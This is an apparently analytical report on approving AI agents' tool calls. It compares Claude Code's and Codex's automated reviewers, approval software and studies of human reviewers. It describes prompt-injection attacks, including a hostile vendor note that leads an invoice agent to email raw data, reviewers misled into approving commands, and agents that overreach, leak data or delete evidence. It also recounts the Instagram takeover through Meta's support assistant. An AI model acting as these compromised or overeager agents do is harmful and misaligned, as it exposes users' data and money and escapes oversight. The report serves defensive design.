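One argument for replacing human reviewers is that they approve almost every request. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show that, because most prompts concern harmless commands, and Codex's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, which is stronger evidence of fatigue.

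In auto mode, file reads and other calls that can't change anything run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because a programmer can reverse them. Most other calls, including web requests and calls to outside services, go to a second model for review. This model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the call, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. The second review reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of real calls, but it also raised the share of overeager actions, those that went beyond what the user wanted, that were missed from 6.6% to 17%.

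Codex starts with a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Its automated reviewer checks only certain calls to outside tools and requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer refuses seven, and the agent finds a safer route in four of those cases, so a person has to deal with three requests instead of 720.

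| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Material the reviewer receives | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results |
| Missed overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Missed attacks | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
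| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | Up to 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |

These figures come from the reviewers' first versions, and the two columns can't be used to rank the products because each company used its own cases. The 17% is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Codex's 0.7% covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the extra misses minor.

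What the reviewers receive could matter a great deal for the invoice agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they can contain hostile text, so its reviewer would never see the vendor's note. It would have the user's request, which was only for summary totals, and could also have the call that copied rows into report.csv, so it might well catch the mismatch. But if the agent attached an existing file whose contents appeared only in a tool result, the reviewer would have to judge the attachment without knowing what was in it.

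Codex's reviewer can use such results. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find the raw rows in the file, but it could also read the hostile note. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Claude Code and Codex both return a refusal to the agent with a reason, and instruct it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. Claude Code stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops it after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Because the agent can try again after a refusal, a false alarm often leads only to another attempt. The limits also restrict how many times a compromised agent can try to get a harmful action approved.

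In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Business instructions are often as vague. "Sort out the overdue invoices" could mean sending reminders or paying them, and a reviewer that treats it as permission for both could let the agent make a very expensive mistake.

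Anthropic later compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own company's money might do better. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had blocked only six of those, so adding an inattentive person behind the automated reviewer would catch very few more commands like these.

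Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. The Claude result is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because those models failed only 0.09% of the time without it. Claude Opus 5, one of the three, did worse on FrontierBreach, so harder attacks exist. The Codex result is more informative about reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, so the reviewer was associated with a drop of more than two-thirds.

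Auto mode's first published rates give an automated reviewer d = 0.83 and r = 0.004 in the decision formula. If p and v stay the same and the review costs almost nothing, it is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about $100, compared with $4,300 for the human reviewer. That makes automated review attractive for the many calls whose possible loss is too small to justify interrupting a person. The rates come from coding, so a company would have to measure them again on invoices and email.

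The case for letting agents make large payments without a person's approval is much weaker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and OpenAI says its reviewer does not guarantee security.

### The Instagram account seizures

In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, which could help users recover a lost account. The attacker would ask the assistant to use a new email address for someone else's account. The system then sent a password reset link to that address, which let the attacker change the password and lock out the owner.

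The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. The accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official briefly carried pro-Iranian images, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers could also read private messages and contact details. They said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

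Meta's breach notice, quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), attributes the breach to a bug in a separate part of the code. The system didn't check that the email address matched the one on the account. Meta disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

A reset link gives whoever receives it control of the account, but a company that sorted calls by tool name could easily have put this call in a low tier, since sending the link looks like routine customer service. Calls that change who can sign in, where reset links go or who may approve payments belong in the same tier as payments and deletions, even though they move no money and delete nothing.

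Asking the user to confirm would not have helped, because the user was the attacker. The approval had to come from the account's owner, for example through the address already on file. Similarly, the gym agent's user could have approved the cancellation, but the place belonged to someone else.

Software can compare two email addresses consistently and at almost no cost, so Meta didn't need a person's judgement for most requests. Some genuine owners would fail that comparison because they have lost access to their old address, and their requests should wait for a person.

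## Carrying an approval from request to execution

An approval protects a company only if the call that runs is the one a person agreed to. Software outside the model has to intercept the call, save the agent's state, find an approver, show them the request, record the answer, check that nothing has changed and run the call once. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to email report.csv to the auditor, and the company holds all outside email for approval.

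### Intercepting the call

The hold for approval belongs in the software between the model and the tool, where the agent can't skip it. For example, Dapr, an open-source system for running distributed programs, lets a company register functions called hooks that run before every tool call, according to its *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop*. A hook can let the call through, change its arguments, refuse it or require a person's approval.

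Dapr runs the hooks in order and stops at the first one that does anything except let the call through. A hook that only tidies an email address could therefore keep a later approval hook from running. Registering the approval hook first avoids this.

AWS's *Tools*, the documentation for Amazon's agent platform Bedrock AgentCore, includes a sample tool named approve_purchase, which the agent calls to request a person's approval. Because the agent has to choose to call it, an agent that also had a tool for buying things directly could skip the request.

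The purchase itself can use the same mechanism. The sample is an inline function, a tool that AgentCore doesn't run. AgentCore pauses the agent and passes the call to the company's own code, which can ask a person for approval and then make the purchase with credentials the agent never has. AgentCore also gives every session a tool for running shell commands unless the company restricts the list of tools, so a careful company would check that the agent can't buy or send anything through it.

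### Saving the agent's place

An approver may take seconds or days to answer, so keeping the agent's process open while it waits is fragile. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that code which blocks AgentCore's health checks during the wait can end the session after 15 minutes. The usual solution is to save the conversation, the results so far and the pending call, then reload them after the decision. Dapr keeps pending approvals in storage that survives a restart, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar saved state for agents built with OpenAI's tools.

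Resuming after an approval can repeat earlier steps. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a program that makes the tool calls, and the program starts again from the beginning when a person approves a held call. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* explains that completed calls replay from a log, so an email sent before the pause isn't sent again.

However, the replayed results may be out of date. If the program read a supplier's balance on Monday and the approver answers on Friday, the program continues with Monday's balance. Before a payment runs, the software should reread the balance and the payee's bank details.

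### Finding someone who may decide

The software should use company rules to choose the approver and a sign-in to confirm their identity. If the agent could name its own approver, hostile text could direct the request to an accomplice. Cloudflare's sample approval page sends the name "admin" from the browser, and its sample for several approvers compares whatever names it receives. A developer who copied that code without adding a sign-in check would let one person approve twice under two names.

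For some calls, the requester and the approver should be different people. According to *Set up tool confirmation*, from the business software maker Creatio, a company can have either the user chatting with the agent or another reviewer confirm an action. The default is another reviewer. Confirmation by the user can catch an agent's misunderstanding, but it doesn't stop an employee who deliberately asks the agent to pay a fake supplier. A separate reviewer can, but they also need to see the original request. Otherwise they won't know, for example, that the auditor was supposed to get only summary totals.

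In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a company can send a request for information to several people, but Microsoft's *Human in the loop* explains that the workflow uses the first response. Adding recipients therefore doesn't necessarily add more review. If two people must agree, the company needs a process that waits for both.

The approver should also answer through a channel that the agent can't control. An agent that operates the user's browser could press an approve button on a web page. Email is no better if the agent can read the approver's mailbox. In that case, a company should avoid the method in AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, where the workflow waits for a user to respond to an email. A phone app with its own sign-in would be safer.

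Attackers can also forge approval requests. The approve and reject buttons in Microsoft's approval emails work only when the email comes from Microsoft's standard account. The request always names the workflow's creator, which makes it harder to pose as someone else.

### Showing the recorded call

The approver should see a description that the software generates from the recorded call, because the agent's own summary could be wrong. An agent that had followed the vendor's note, or made an ordinary mistake, might write "Send the summary totals to the auditor" while attaching the raw rows. The recorded call contains the full address, message and attachment that the software would send. Dapr's example puts the actual arguments into the approver's instructions.

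A company can lose this information without noticing. For example, it might run an AgentCore agent from a workflow in Step Functions, AWS's service for business workflows. According to AWS's *Invoke Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness with Step Functions*, the workflow receives only the text of the agent's final message, without the tool calls. If the company built its approval notice from that text, the reviewer would see only the agent's account of those calls.

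AWS recommends that reviewers also see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. The reasoning can help explain an unusual request, but an attacker may have influenced it, so it should appear below the recorded call, labeled as the agent's explanation.

### Binding the approval to one call

An approval should cover one tool, one set of arguments, one recipient and one version of each file. One sample in Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, a guide for a web programming framework, lets the user answer "always" and stores that answer under the tool's name alone. A user who chose "always" for an email to a colleague would also have approved every later email to anyone, with any attachment.

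The recipient should be an actual address, because a contact called "Auditor" or a mailing group could refer to different people by the time the email goes out. For the attachment, the software can use a fingerprint (cryptographic hash), a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single byte gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one.

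If H is the function that computes fingerprints, the software can store one value for the whole call:

a = H(tool, recipient, subject, message, H(file)).

Just before sending, the system computes the value again from the current call and file, and continues only if it matches the earlier value. It must send the same bytes that it checked, because if it reopens the file to attach it, the contents could have changed since the check. A link to a shared document needs different treatment, since the document can change while the link stays the same.

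Some systems let the approver edit the call. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an employee with five days of leave who asks for three, then changes the number on the form to 100. The agent checked only the original number, so the company's leave system has to check the new one. The stored value also has to cover the edited call.

An approval also needs a limit on how long the software waits for an answer and a limit on how long a "yes" stays valid. Without the second limit, someone could approve a payment in March and the software could make it in June, after the supplier had changed banks.

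If nobody answers an approval request, the safe default is usually to block the call. Dapr refuses it automatically after a timeout, which is five minutes in its sample configuration. Creatio returns a refusal to the agent, which continues without running the tool. Blocking can still do harm if the call would have stopped a leak or paid a bill on its due date, so urgent requests need a backup approver.

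Finally, each approval should work only once. The software can check an approval and mark it as used in a single database operation, so that two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed. A crash is harder to handle, because a server that fails just after sending an email may restart with no record of whether the message went out. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore repeats, but ordinary email has no such protection, so the software should ask a person to check the sent folder before it tries again.

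### When the approved file changes

Suppose that at 10:00 the agent writes report.csv with only the summary totals and proposes to email it to the auditor. The software holds the call and stores a copy of the file and the file's fingerprint. At 10:25, another run of the agent reads the vendor's note and overwrites report.csv with the raw invoice rows. The finance manager opens the request at 10:40, sees the saved copy with the totals and approves the email.

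The tool, recipient, message and file name still match, so if the software checked only those, it would send the auditor the raw rows. But it also computes the current file's fingerprint and finds a mismatch. It cancels the approval and asks the manager to approve or refuse a new request that shows the file's current contents.

The software could have sent its saved copy of the 10:00 file instead. This is probably better for a finished summary, because the manager approved exactly that copy and doesn't have to review anything again. Returning the call for review makes more sense when the new version might contain a needed correction.

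A fingerprint can show that a file has changed, but not whether the original was safe. If the raw rows had already been in the file at 10:00, the fingerprints would have matched, and the email would have gone out unless the manager noticed the rows. Trivial changes also alter the fingerprint, so a spreadsheet program that inserts a new time stamp each time it saves may trigger a second review of identical numbers.

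### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol connects a client, the software that runs the agent, to servers, the programs that offer tools. It requires clients to distrust tool labels from untrusted servers, but most of its rules on approval are only recommendations. Under the protocol, clients should show the user a tool's inputs, ask before sensitive operations and let a person deny calls. Because these are recommendations and the protocol doesn't prescribe how to follow them, a client that ran every call without asking could still comply.

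A server can also pause a call to ask for information. The July 2026 revision, summarised in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), removed lasting sessions, so the server can't rely on one to store the paused call's state. It can instead send that state to the client, which must return it unchanged when it retries the call.

The rules for the packet in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) resemble those for a good approval. The server must treat the packet as if an attacker controlled it, and must protect it against tampering if it affects what someone may do. The server should also put the user's identity, a short expiry and a fingerprint of the call's main arguments in the packet, and reject it if it has expired or if the identity or fingerprint doesn't match.

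These checks don't prevent someone from using the same packet twice for the same call before it expires, so a server that needs single use has to enforce it separately. When a call refers to a file, the fingerprint of the arguments may cover only the file's name, such as "report.csv". A company that cares about the contents should add a fingerprint of the contents as well.

An answer also does not prove that a person gave it. The protocol allows the client to collect the information from the user or from other sources, so a faulty or compromised client could answer "yes" without asking the user. A bank that offers a payment tool could reduce this risk by having the customer approve the payment on the bank's own website. The protocol supports this through a web link that takes the user outside the client.

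### How the products differ

| Product | How it holds a call | Main work left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore inline function | Pauses the agent and passes the call to the company's code | Build the approval screen and run the tool safely |
| Step Functions | Pauses a workflow until an application returns a token, for up to a year | Tie the token to the exact call and file |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Pauses a task for months or longer | Verify the approver and recheck old data |
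| Cloudflare Code Mode | Records the operation and its arguments, then pauses the program | Verify the approver and check file versions |
| Copilot Studio tool approval | Pauses the call and asks in the agent's channel, such as Teams | Choose the tools and add a separate channel where needed |

AWS's older product, Bedrock Agents, has a simpler yes-or-no option. It returns the proposed operation with a unique identifier and runs it only if the user confirms, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. The product closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. AgentCore's inline functions are the replacement.

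AgentCore stores the original call and ignores any copy that the company's code sends back. A duplicate, outdated or replayed result can't resume the agent. But the company's code runs the tool, so AgentCore can't stop that code from sending an email twice before reporting one result.

Step Functions gives a company more control over long waits. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains that the workflow issues a random token and continues only when an application returns it. If the wait times out, the service generates a new token. AWS recommends that the approval application hold the credentials for returning tokens, so that reviewers work only through the application.

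The step that runs an AgentCore agent can't wait for such a token and can run for at most 15 minutes. Stopping the workflow doesn't stop the agent. If the agent had its own email tool, it could send report.csv while the workflow was waiting for the finance manager, or after the manager had refused. In a safer workflow, the agent drafts the email, the workflow waits for approval, and a later step that the agent can't reach sends the email.

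Copilot Studio's approach requires less programming. Microsoft's *RM570434* (2026), a product roadmap entry from 1 September, describes a switch that requires approval for a particular tool, whatever the agent's instructions. The feature was still in development, with release planned for that month. The user can approve the call, approve for the rest of the session, or deny the call. If session approval covers every later use of the tool, a user who chooses it for a harmless email could also be approving the one with the raw rows.

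### Delay, lost work and batches

Approvals can slow an agent down a great deal. If a task has eight held calls and each waits 45 minutes for an answer, one after another, the waiting takes six hours. If the agent can prepare all eight before anyone reviews them, the wait might be only 45 minutes. AgentCore partly supports this because the company's code can answer several adjacent calls together. Grouping calls doesn't help when a later call depends on the result of an earlier one.

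Batch approval makes it easier to miss a bad item. With 40 payments on one page and a single approve button, a reviewer may look at only the total and the first few names. The software should let reviewers refuse individual payments and bind the approval to each payment separately, so that if one supplier's bank details later change, only that payment has to return for review.

A standing approval avoids the wait for routine calls. AWS advises companies to limit each approval to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, to make it easy to revoke, and not to approve all future uses of a tool. A company could reasonably give standing approval for a monthly email to the auditor. But the attachment will be different each month, so a fingerprint can't protect it. The software would need another rule, such as allowing only files with the expected summary columns.

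Work is also lost when an approval request expires. The agent may have spent an hour preparing a payment that nobody reviewed, and must then check the invoice and balance again. Reminders can help if they come early enough. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and refers the request to a manager after 24 hours, which would be too late for a bill due the same day.

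## Whether people catch harmful requests

Software can pause a tool call, show it accurately and tie the approval to one version of a file, but a person still has to recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In the most detailed experiment on approval screens for agents, people approved between 24% and 55% of harmful requests, depending on what the screen showed them. Reviewers in real companies probably approve a larger share, because they see harmful requests much less often than people in experiments.

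### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues, who devised the invoice example, asked 80 unpaid volunteers from social media to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person used one of four screens and judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The simplest screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also gave the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the request. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction at the top and stated just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would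 go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
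| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate in the first column could fall just because a screen makes people refuse everything, so the second column is an important check. Out of 120 harmful and 120 good requests per screen, people using the consequence screen approved 37 fewer harmful requests and seven fewer good ones than people using the conventional prompt. They were mostly better at telling the two apart, and also slightly more cautious.

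Most of the improvement came from showing people more evidence. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower when the screen stated the consequence. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the second drop at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Stating the consequence may therefore not have reduced unsafe approvals. It probably did save time, because the median decision was 5.4 seconds faster than with the log, with an interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

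The consequence screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with each. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. The statements in the study were also always correct, but the monitor that would generate them in a real product misses some violations. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to a confident statement that is wrong.

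### The workload for 1,000 requests

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 requests that need approval, and one of them is harmful. If reviewers performed as the volunteers did, the two extreme screens would give these results:

| | Conventional prompt | Consequence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Good requests refused | 83 | 142 |
| Chance of approving the harmful request | 55% | 24% |

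The times are the median decision time multiplied by 1,000. They are rough, because a few very slow decisions can raise a total without affecting the median.

The better screen cuts the chance of a miss by 31 percentage points, but it takes 4.7 more hours and causes about 58 more wrong refusals. Over many such batches, reviewers would spend about 15 more hours and wrongly refuse about 190 more requests for each additional harmful request they stopped. That is reasonable if the harmful request would have sent out the customer database, but excessive if it would have sent a colleague the wrong draft.

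The formula for deciding when to ask a person gives a similar result. In its example, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence screen raises the break-even loss slightly, from about $4,300 to about $4,500, because the extra wrong refusals cancel out the better detection. The consequence screen is better for losses above about $4,700. For a $50,000 payment, it's worth about $14 more per request than the conventional prompt.

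Refusals are also less likely to be correct when harm is rare. In the study, about 84% of refusals were correct with either screen, because half of the requests were harmful. Among the 1,000 requests, only about one refusal in 190 would be correct. A reviewer who keeps hearing from colleagues that the refused emails were fine has good reason to refuse less often, which makes the next harmful request more likely to get through.

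### When harmful requests are rare

For this reason, the study by Hossain and colleagues probably overstates how well real reviewers catch harmful requests. About half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, so they had reason to stay suspicious, and they made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. They also had nothing to lose, which could have made them less careful, but rarity strongly affects even professionals with a great deal at stake.

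The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

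Besides seeing cancer more often, the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. That knowledge would normally make people less careful, so it can't easily explain why they missed fewer cancers there. Their false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), although that difference could be chance. The combination of more misses and fewer false alarms in the clinic suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see.

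The radiologists' odds of a miss were about three times higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. That figure doesn't transfer directly to approval decisions, because searching an image differs from comparing an email with an instruction. As an illustration, though, if rarity had the same effect on approval decisions, reviewers would miss the harmful request about 50% of the time with the consequence screen and 79% with the conventional prompt. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people looking for rare targets raise fewer false alarms and decide faster, so the other figures in the workload table would probably fall. A company might therefore see approvals go quickly and smoothly while its reviewers were missing more harmful requests.

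In the closest test with an agent, which supports the same conclusion, Anthropic's paid testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. No published study seems to have tested whether finance or legal staff who approve an agent's calls as part of their job catch rare harmful requests.

### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation means that people respond less to something as they encounter it more often. Someone who has clicked through 300 harmless prompts may approve the 301st without reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it's wrong. Either can affect a reviewer without the other. For example, a new employee on the first day has no habit of clicking through prompts, but may still assume that the agent has chosen the right file for an auditor.

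Research on habituation is much older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study of Android phones by Felt and colleagues, who found that few users paid attention to or understood the permissions apps requested during installation. People are likely to react the same way to an approval prompt that looks the same for a calendar entry and a bank transfer.

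People do not always ignore warnings. In a large field study of browser security warnings, published in 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the warnings' effectiveness depended strongly on their design. A sensible approval gate would therefore make a risky request look different from a routine one and put the reason for concern where the reviewer has to see it.

Poor prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to decide sensibly. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine but can authorise anything inside the script. These reports cover only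 cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often either problem leads to damage.

Automation bias is harder to notice, because the reviewer may be working hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed all the checks provided. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the review.

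Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants fixed the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the defects than beginners (57.1% against 16.7%), while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For invoices, this suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of the accounts matters more than their knowledge of the agent.

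A visible mistake by the agent made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it is consistent with one success being enough to restore trust.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows over time because people who supervise an agent lose practice at the work they are supposed to check. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A finance manager who hasn't reconciled an account by hand for two years may no longer notice when a total looks wrong.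 This is plausible for agents, but the direct evidence is still mostly short experiments and self-reports.

### Working alongside a compromised agent

An approval prompt shows the reviewer that there is something to decide, but a person doing ordinary work with an agent may have no such cue. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether 303 people would notice that an attacker had made their agent act against them. Participants believed they were only completing office and everyday tasks.

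Each person did three of nine tasks with a simulated agent. In one task, people chose the best job candidate while hidden text in a CV influenced the agent's ranking. In another, they handled email while the agent sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence. An AI travel agent raised a competitor's price to favour one supplier, and a coding agent recommended a malicious software package. The remaining tasks involved cover letters, a medical report, code assessment, a web search, and bookings in which the agent leaked information from an unrelated task.

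The researchers compared three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, and an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
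| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The often-quoted 8.6% is therefore the rate with the weakest warning, and the overall rate was 14.1%. Only 2.7% of the people who saw just the notice could correctly describe the attack. The paper divides participants into three groups of about 100 in one place, but into groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, noticed an attack, which is higher than the other rates, perhaps because those are per task. On any of these counts, most people missed the attacks.

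Every task in Li and colleagues' study contained an attack, so the study can't show how many people would have found something odd about an honest agent. The results also shouldn't be compared directly with those of Hossain and colleagues, who asked people to judge each request. Li and colleagues measured whether people became suspicious without being asked to judge requests, and they rarely did.

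Technical experts did no better than other participants. With the notice at the start, 6.8% of them noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. In the task with the malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take its honesty for granted. That could be right, but the overall gap is under three percentage points between groups of 69 and 114 people, which could easily be chance. Programming skill helped in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, probably because the fault there was in the code itself, which participants knew they had to check.

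Interrupting people with an alert helped most when they could easily check the problem. The share who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task and from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. People can see a bad cover letter on the page, but they have to go looking for a secret email. An alert for a business agent should therefore link to the evidence, such as the sent message or the changed bank details.

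Reminders and alerts also often increased trust in the agent among people who missed the attack. Some explained that the warnings made the system seem well protected. Alerts also require software that can recognise suspicious output. If the software misses an attack, the user gets no alert and may trust the agent more because of earlier warnings.

### Fewer prompts

If people tire of prompts, an obvious remedy is to ask less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

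One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven that went too far, after a model let the other eight, all harmless, through. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
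|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in this test. The group that wrote its own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged everything. Yan found a similar result using only the participants from the first, fully randomised round. The rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

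The main reason was that people avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Every private-data action in the scenario went too far, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only ten of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and keeping the choice open was reasonable. But an "ask" rule limits nothing by itself. A company would do better to have an administrator block calls that no legitimate task needs, rather than let each user decide.

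The overreaching actions were mild, and some approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to cause much fatigue, so the study is weak evidence about someone who answers 100 prompts every day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models that situation. In its simulation, review becomes less useful once the reviewer's load passes a certain point. The model has no data from human reviewers, so a company can't use it to find where that point lies.

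Removing prompts also doesn't guarantee that people will use the saved attention well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, finds that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. They may be relying on interrupting the agent to catch what they miss in the requests, which is risky when an action takes effect before anyone can stop it.

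### Planted test requests

Another remedy is to make harmful requests less rare by planting fake ones, much as airports do with baggage screening. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's bag, notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test, and records who missed it. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

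Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find the real ones. They had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a real T in only 10% of the displays. Adding test displays, followed by feedback, improved detection of the real targets without a noticeable rise in false alarms. It worked equally well whether the researchers spread the tests through the session or grouped them in the middle. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common and that the feedback wasn't essential.

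The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When the students had to look for two different letters, the tests mainly helped them find the letter that the tests included more often. A company that plants only fake bank-detail changes may therefore train its staff to catch those, but do little to help them notice an email with the wrong attachment.

Planted cases can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared them with the Australian practice of having two people read each scan and a third settle disagreements. Their laboratory volunteers searched for letters in one experiment and simulated tumours in another. Planted cases raised both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell a target from a harmless shape. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical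 trial. The same pattern could still be worthwhile in an approval gate for large payments, because a wrong refusal can be resolved with a phone call, while missing a harmful request loses the money.

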